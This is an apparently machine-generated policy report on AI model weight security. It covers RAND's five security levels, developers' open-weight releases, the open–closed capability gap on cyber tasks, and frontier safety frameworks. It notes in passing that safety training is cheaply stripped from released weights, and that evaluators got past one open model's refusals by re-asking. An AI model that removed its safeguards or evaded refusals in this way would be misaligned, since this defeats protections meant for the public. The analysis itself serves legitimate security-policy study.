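# Whether AI developers' open-weight releases undercut their case for costly weight security

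## What are model weights, and why do developers spend money guarding them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces an answer by running the user's question through billions of them, so anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough computing hardware can run the model. Meta, OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, but they keep the weights of their strongest models secret and describe the theft of those weights as dangerous. Guarding them well is expensive and slows research. The free release of somewhat weaker models raises the questions of what developers still gain from this expense and whether they can consistently publish some weights while guarding others.

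### Open-weight and closed models

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a model open if anyone with the skill and the hardware can download its weights, run them and train them further. "Open-weight" is the more exact term, and "open source" is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without the code that trained them. A licence restrains only people who intend to obey it, because it doesn't change what the weights can do on somebody's own machine.

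A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls. The public can often still use the model through an app or a programming interface, and some developers let customers fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In both cases, users send requests to the company's machines and receive only answers, so the company can filter and log requests and answers, ban customers, and fix a flaw for everyone at once.

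Someone who holds the weights is free of these controls. A model learns to refuse requests through training, and further training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on how much access to grant to whom, reviews the experiments and finds this kind of safety behaviour shallow and cheap to reverse once the weights are available. Hosting is not a perfect barrier, since researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. But a developer can shut down such a service, while it has no way to recall weights that someone else holds. The holder can also run the model unmonitored and make as many copies as storage allows. Bengio and colleagues add that an attacker can study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

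Developers cannot take back weights they have published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or upload it elsewhere. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw a month after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern and calls for worst-case tests before release, including deliberately retraining models to cause harm. Theft is about as hard to undo, but at first only the thief has the weights, whereas publication makes them available to everyone. A spy agency has good reason to keep stolen weights to itself, while a criminal might sell or post them.

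### Three claims for weight security

People who argue for guarding weights usually make three claims together, and it is possible to accept one and doubt the others.

One reason to guard model weights is that theft enables misuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from a company's best model and spread the unrestricted version widely. Bengio and colleagues note that a thief would also lack the legal, commercial and reputational worries that restrain a legitimate developer. The danger depends on what the model can do, because stealing a model that could not help anyone cause serious harm would not endanger the public. It also depends on the thief's hardware. CSET observes that many people lack the computing power to use even free models at scale, so organised groups are a greater worry than individuals acting alone.

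Another claim is that theft gives a rival state or company a lead. Stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and intensify a race between countries, according to *AI Security Priorities*. US lawmaker Ro Khanna gave a similar warning about Chinese theft of American models in October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a future company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access to it, and that whoever stole the weights would get a copy of the research workforce.

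Competitors can also catch up without stealing weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that China-based AI companies were using distillation against American models. Distillation involves collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them, without taking the original's weights (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Even perfect weight security would not prevent this, which limits how much of a lead it can preserve on its own.

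The last claim is that theft destroys a commercial asset. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. That money paid for the weights, which a competitor could reproduce only with the data, the computing power and the methods. RAND, the American research institute that published the report, estimated that a thief could use a stolen copy with only the model's basic design and less than half a cent of computing per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Companies had this motive for guarding weights long before anyone talked about public safety. It gives shareholders a reason to pay for security, but on its own gives legislators much less reason to require it.

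RAND also wrote that once a model is public, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". In its view, the decision to publish a future model should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, to work out how much protection is enough. It sorted hacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, and for each class it defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) that would probably stop such attacks. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

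| Level | Attacker it should stop | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Groundwork that every higher level includes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on central servers; encryption in transit; hardware login keys; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access; narrow software interfaces that resist copying; joint approval of sensitive steps; two independent layers of defence |
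| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect weights during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the few most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; extremely trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about the levels towards the bottom of the table. It says a system at SL2, SL3 or SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve, and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others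 thought no system would much hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgement, and there is no public test that would settle the disagreement.

The main update concerns the top security level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began in March 2025. Their draft standard of March 2026 describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. The standard covers tampering as well as theft. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, not to adopt it today, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Companies would therefore need to start early on the buildings and chips that take years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,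 July 2026) extended RAND's approach from finished weights to the methods behind them.

### What the developers say they meet

Companies' written rules tie security to what a model can do, but companies seldom say where they stand on RAND's scale. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the EA Forum, reviewed their earlier statements. Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, which the essay considered credible but inadequate. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised its risks but did not name the attackers it could stop, and the essay guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker put most leading laboratories at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, but stressed that this was an estimate.

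The most recent ratings are not much higher. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

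Anthropic conceded much the same thing in August, which weakens that objection. According to Faisal, the company said in a risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It also said that its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer meets that bar. A company's admission against its own interest is better evidence than two anonymous sources, and here they agree. Of the three companies that both publish some weights and guard others, the *Financial Times* placement covers only OpenAI, so Google's and Meta's current levels remain unknown.

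### What it costs

None of these companies appears to publish what it spends on guarding weights. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* she saw a mismatch between what the laboratories say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot measure that mismatch without the budgets, but they can describe the kind of sacrifice each level requires.

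Up to SL2, the measures are mostly good industry practice, and a large technology company would want many of them anyway. SL3 starts to take up staff time, because colleagues have to approve one another's sensitive actions and fewer people can access the weights directly. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better software interfaces make restricting access less disruptive, since many researchers need to use a model but not to read its weights.

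From SL4 upwards, the main drawback of tighter security is slower work. RAND expected "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" there than at lower levels. Under the SL5 draft, training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings would all happen inside sealed enclaves, where no code runs until somebody has tested and signed it. The most sensitive areas would need two vetted people present. Each enclave would sit in a single building, and any transfer above a set bandwidth would have to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites, and they list the problem as an open question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels of protection for research methods to restrict remote work, travel and communication too.

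Some of what SL5 requires is not yet on the market. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor for protections that the draft would require in the AI chip itself, and commercial chips are designed on the assumption that no attacker has physical access. Developers would have to press chipmakers for changes years in advance. Bengio and colleagues expect some improvements to come quickly and others, such as secure supply chains and facilities, to take years. They add that private companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have.

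Defending against states is the expensive part of weight security, so the case for spending that money depends mostly on the claim about a rival's lead and on the risk of misuse by governments. Anyone worried mainly about criminals can ask for SL3, which is much cheaper and which OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly still do not fully meet.

### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the strongest at the time, and a second leak that might qualify. The sources it cites are about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not counted as theft, though the distinction would matter little to a developer whose weights were circulating online.

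The finding appears to hold for 2026 through early December, despite several breaches that came close. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral in May. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected, and the OECD account does not mention weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a group of unauthorised users who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through a contractor's access in April. They used the model, which is different from stealing its weights. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.

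The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a state that had stolen them would have reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know. Government-standard secrecy doesn't guarantee much either. On the same day as the *Financial Times* story, *The New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool to get into sensitive CIA and FBI networks, a report Reuters also could not verify. Still, people have predicted the theft of a leading model for years, and no stolen model has yet turned up in public use. Companies that pay for the higher security levels are guarding against a predicted loss that nobody has publicly suffered.

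## What have Meta, OpenAI and Google released, and how far behind is it?

Stolen weights are worth most to a thief who cannot download something almost as good, so the value of guarding a model depends partly on which open-weight models are already available. The release gap is how far a developer's best open-weight model is behind its own best closed model. The open–closed gap is how far the best open-weight model from any developer is behind the best closed model from any developer. A company can have a wide release gap while the open–closed gap stays narrow, because other developers, mostly Chinese ones, release stronger open-weight models than it does.

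### The releases

The table lists the main open-weight language models from Meta, OpenAI and Google, with one from Elon Musk's xAI for comparison. The last column gives the best closed model the company had announced by the time of each release.

| Date | Company | Open-weight release | Company's best closed model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta | LLaMA | None |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | None |
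| February 2024 | Google | Gemma | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| June 2024 | Google | Gemma 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | None |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | o3 (GPT-5 followed two days later) |
| August 2025 | xAI | Grok 2.5 | Grok 4 |
| April 2026 | Google | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
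| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder |

Meta has no closed model in the table before 2026 because it used to release the weights of its flagship models. Muse Spark, launched on April 8, 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Outside developers could build on it only if Meta selected them for a private preview. Fortune (2026) described this arrangement as "even more proprietary" than what Meta's rivals sold.

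OpenAI moved in the other direction with its two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). In October 2025 it added gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of the models trained to sort content according to a written policy. Lambert's October 2026 Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, includes a timeline of key open-weight models that lists nothing newer from OpenAI.

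Google has published Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models since 2024. It released Gemma 4, the newest version Lambert mentions, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. This replaced Google's own licence, which had let the company restrict use remotely. OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss.

Anthropic offers Claude only as a hosted service and publishes no comparable open-weight model, so it can argue for expensive weight security without having to explain a release of its own.

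### A recent flagship, a purpose-built model or a retired one

The phrase "one generation behind" could describe most of these releases, but it blurs three practices that give away different things.

On October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a version of a recent flagship model. It has 816 billion parameters, or weights, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the closed model that Muse Spark Open came from. Meta had promised that summer to publish Muse Spark 1.2, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported.

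Meta gave the open version extra safety training because whoever downloads it runs it without the company's filters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considers it much more likely that Meta built this version from Muse Spark 1.2 than that the training damaged the model. Some observers had suspected damage because the open version came out after the newer Muse Spark 1.3. If Lambert is right, the safety training lowered the model's score by one point on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A thief who stole Muse Spark 1.2 now would get little more than the free download.

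OpenAI instead trained separate, smaller models for release. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is roughly 13 times higher. OpenAI drew on techniques from o3 and other internal models, so some of its know-how went into the release, but anyone who wants the weights of o3 itself still has to steal them. (OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses before publishing it, to see how dangerous it could become.)

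Gemma models are also small models built for release. Muse Glimmer is another, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed for agents running on people's own machines. Meta has used two of these practices within about ten weeks, so a statement about "Meta's open models" can be true of models released under only one of them.

xAI publishes models after it has retired them. Grok 2.5 was its best model of 2024, and by the time xAI released the weights in August 2025 it had already brought out Grok 3 and Grok 4. It had earlier published Grok-1, in March 2024, shortly before announcing Grok-1.5. Publishing an old flagship costs a company few sales, because its customers have moved on. It does show outsiders how the company built a leading model at the time, which a purpose-built model like gpt-oss need not do.

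Meta's earlier Llama releases don't fit any of the three, because Meta was publishing its best model, so its release gap was zero until April 2026.

### How wide the release gaps are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough measure of these gaps by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April 2025, and 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss. OpenAI described gpt-oss-120b as close to its o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks. On the ECI, o4-mini is about six points ahead, but the uncertainty is large enough (135 to 148 for gpt-oss-120b) that the two could be level.

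OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.8 by December 2024. By these central estimates, gpt-oss-120b was more than seven months behind OpenAI's closed models when it was released, and the gap has grown since. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. OpenAI's best closed model was then more than 25 points ahead of its main open model. By December 2026, that open model was at a level OpenAI's closed models had reached two years earlier.

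Google's gap is harder to measure because Epoch AI has no ECI score for Gemma 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best closed model when Gemma 4 appeared, scored 156.6. Model size gives a rough idea of what Google holds back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September, the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

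Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match what frontier models could do a year or less earlier. A company that releases only small models, even regularly, may therefore be holding back about a year of progress.

Meta had the narrowest gap of the three at its latest release. Muse Spark Open was about one point below the closed Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 and then, a few days before the open release, Muse Wonder. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Most of Meta's release gap in October therefore came from the difference between Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Wonder, and very little came from the safety training.

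### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the gap between open and closed models averaged four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

The result depends on what "clearly better" means, because every ECI score is an estimate. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. That is a generous test. If the open model's central estimate must exceed the older leader's, the average lag rises to six months.

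For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scores 153.5. Going by the central estimates, Kimi had not yet caught up and was at least five months behind. But the plausible ranges for the two scores overlap heavily, so the 5% test could well count them as level and measure the lag from a later date.

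Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which doesn't require such a test. The average was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap in general ability widened slightly. But the gap varies a good deal from month to month. Mozilla put it at 5 points on September 1, 2026, after Moonshot published Kimi K3.

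#### Mozilla's fit to task lengths

Mozilla made a separate estimate from data published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to the results for open and closed models and found that open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

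Converting that delay into a difference in ability requires the speed of progress. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Mozilla reports that Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks of roughly 12 hours, so the best open model of the same date would manage just under 7 hours. In its summary, Mozilla rates open models slightly higher, saying that both kinds can handle any task under eight hours.

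Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would make up the missing 0.8 of a doubling in about 11 months and then overtake closed ones, but there is little reason to expect that. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the average gap in Epoch AI's broader index grew slightly between its two studies. Mozilla's 4.4-month gap is more useful as a snapshot, and it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

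#### Cyber skills

For weight security, the gap in abilities that could cause serious harm matters more than a general average. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. The easiest are meant for someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released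 four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, a corporate network called The Last Ones, involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing over a long task. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

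AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Safeguards and cost were only minor obstacles. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. At list prices, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Later measurements are in the same range. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and found GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, and the two models performed about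 equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Even if the lag stays steady, open-weight models are becoming more dangerous as closed models do.

### Why the estimates differ

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure for the gap, using a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

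| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average, 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
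| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it at different times. The lag is smallest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI's average includes the long waits between releases, so it will usually be higher than a release-day figure.

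The gap also depends on the skill tested. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead of every closed model on a test of website building and half a point behind the leader on command-line work. But on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months, longer than its general average, in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, a skill unrelated to hacking.

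Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. AISI uses its own tasks, which could be one reason its range extends further than the general estimates. Epoch AI adds that the leading laboratories do not always release their best models, which outsiders then cannot score. Both problems would make the real gap larger than the published figures.

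An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much weaker, if the closed models have just made a large jump. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend in the spring. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it the strongest open-weight model yet at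 offensive cyber tasks, but still well behind the leading US models. That finding is compatible with a lag of a few months.

For cyber skills, a range of four to seven months is better supported than any single number. For general ability, estimates from the different methods range from three to six months, and the lag is nearer three months soon after a strong open release.

### Where American open models rank

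Chinese developers now release the best free models, and most American releases have been weaker. But when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's calculation, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro came in November 2026. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b a year after Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had already been free for eleven days. Epoch AI scores Qwen3-235B at 145.8, five points above gpt-oss-120b.

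Lambert places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind Kimi K3, which had been out since July, and GLM-5.3, out since August. Meta called it the most capable US open-weight model, which was accurate at the time, and Lambert agrees that it led by a good margin. He estimates that without it and Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He thinks the two releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

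The original Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, when Meta kept it closed. Kimi K2.6, released less than two weeks later, scored 151.6, so publishing Muse Spark in April would probably have raised the capability of the best model anyone could download. But by October, Chinese developers had already published stronger models than the version Meta released.

Amazon has since taken the lead among American open-weight developers with Ergo, whose weights it published on December 1, 2026. Raschka scores Ergo at 323, the level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before his comparison. The best American open-weight model is therefore about six months behind the closed frontier, while the best Chinese one is about three months behind.

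Neither gpt-oss nor Muse Spark Open narrowed the gap in general ability between open and closed models, because a better open-weight model was already available when each was released. If Meta had cancelled its October release, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would still have been available to anyone with the hardware to run them.

A model can still matter without being the best. According to Lambert, Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. Chinese models still lead in total use on at least one large service, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used there in August, and seven of the eight were Chinese. A release like Muse Spark Open may give capable AI to people and companies that avoid Chinese models, but it gives a determined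 attacker little that wasn't already freely available.

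## What do the companies' own rules say about releasing and guarding models?

A company could test every model for dangerous abilities, publish the weights of those below a set threshold, and guard the weights of those above it. Google could then publish Gemma and guard Gemini without contradicting itself. Google, OpenAI and Meta have similar written rules, but these leave some room to publish models above the threshold, and the companies also guard models below it.

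The documents are frontier safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies have published one. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed.

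### Google's thresholds and the security each one calls for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for harm that would be significant but not severe.

Before Google first offers a new frontier model to outsiders, it runs what it calls early warning evaluations, giving the model software tools and extra computing power to bring out its full ability. It sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to trigger if the model might reach that level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves more safeguards, but if the model is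 far from the critical level, Google may just adjust the alert.

The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, are supposed to prevent misuse of a model that Google offers. Security mitigations are supposed to stop people from stealing or altering the weights. Google recommends a security level for each critical level:

| Critical level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
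|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ |
| AI research acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
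| AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The numbers refer to RAND's scale, though Google adopts only the goals of each level and not RAND's lists of measures. Google created Level 2+ itself, adding measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to SL2 to defend against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

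Google stops at 2+ in the first three rows. For weapons, it justifies this by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be good enough hackers to steal it. This is a reasonable argument for moderate security, but not for publishing the model, because publication would give those people the weights. A company can therefore spend fairly little on guarding a model and still have a strong reason not to release it.

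Google accepts that states might want a model's weights for its cyber abilities. It thinks automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage after such a theft, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

The expensive levels appear only in the last two rows. A thief with a model that speeds up AI research could use it to build still more powerful ones. Google still recommends only level 3 for acceleration, because it expects the speed-up to come from many models working inside a company's own processes, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights. It recommends level 4 only for full automation, and adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It does not recommend level 5 for any of its thresholds.

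Google's own rules base the case for costly security on models' ability to do AI research, not on their use in weapons or hacking. Releasing a small model like Gemma gives away much less of that ability.

### What Google may publish

If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for any further development or deployment, whether Google hosts the model or publishes its weights.

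A model that reaches a misuse level has to pass two tests. Deployment mitigations must bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and security must be adequate. Google can meet the security test in any of three ways:

- it applies the recommended level;
- it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models;
- it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

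The third option is an explicit exception to guarding everything above the threshold. The first test still applies, though, and would be hard for an open-weight model to pass. Google notes that releasing weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards", so the remaining risk after publication would be close to the risk with no safeguards.

In judging the remaining risk of misuse, however, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons, its own model probably adds little to that risk. Google's fuller explanation of this factor uses a non-Google model as its example. If Google's own models counted too, one Gemma release could help to justify the next. Google may also lower its recommended security when a model isn't meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection.

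Together, these clauses would let Google publish a model above its own threshold, or guard it less, once someone else had published an equally dangerous one. The deployment tests for AI research include the comparison of security levels but not the clause about other public models.

#### Gemma

Google says it conducts the full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For models behind the frontier, it "may" run a lighter check to see whether the full one is necessary. Gemma models are much smaller and weaker than Gemini, so the framework gives Google a lot of discretion over how thoroughly to test them.

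Google's February 2024 technical report on the first Gemma models acknowledged that publishing weights is irreversible and that the harms of open models were not yet well understood. It also argued that the release would hardly affect overall risk, because larger systems were already available. Google made this marginal-risk argument three months before the first version of the framework. For Gemma 3 in 2025, Google used multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and judged it low. That result fits the simple principle better, since it concerns what the model itself can do. But it is fairly thin evidence, because such a test measures what a model can recall, not how much it would help someone carry out an attack.

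A capability threshold is also less reliable for deciding whether to publish a model than whether to host one, because published weights cannot be recalled. Google warns in its framework that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them. It promises to revisit its assessments as incidents occur, but that would be too late for a published Gemma model. Google might be expected to set a wider safety margin for open releases, but it does not.

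### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

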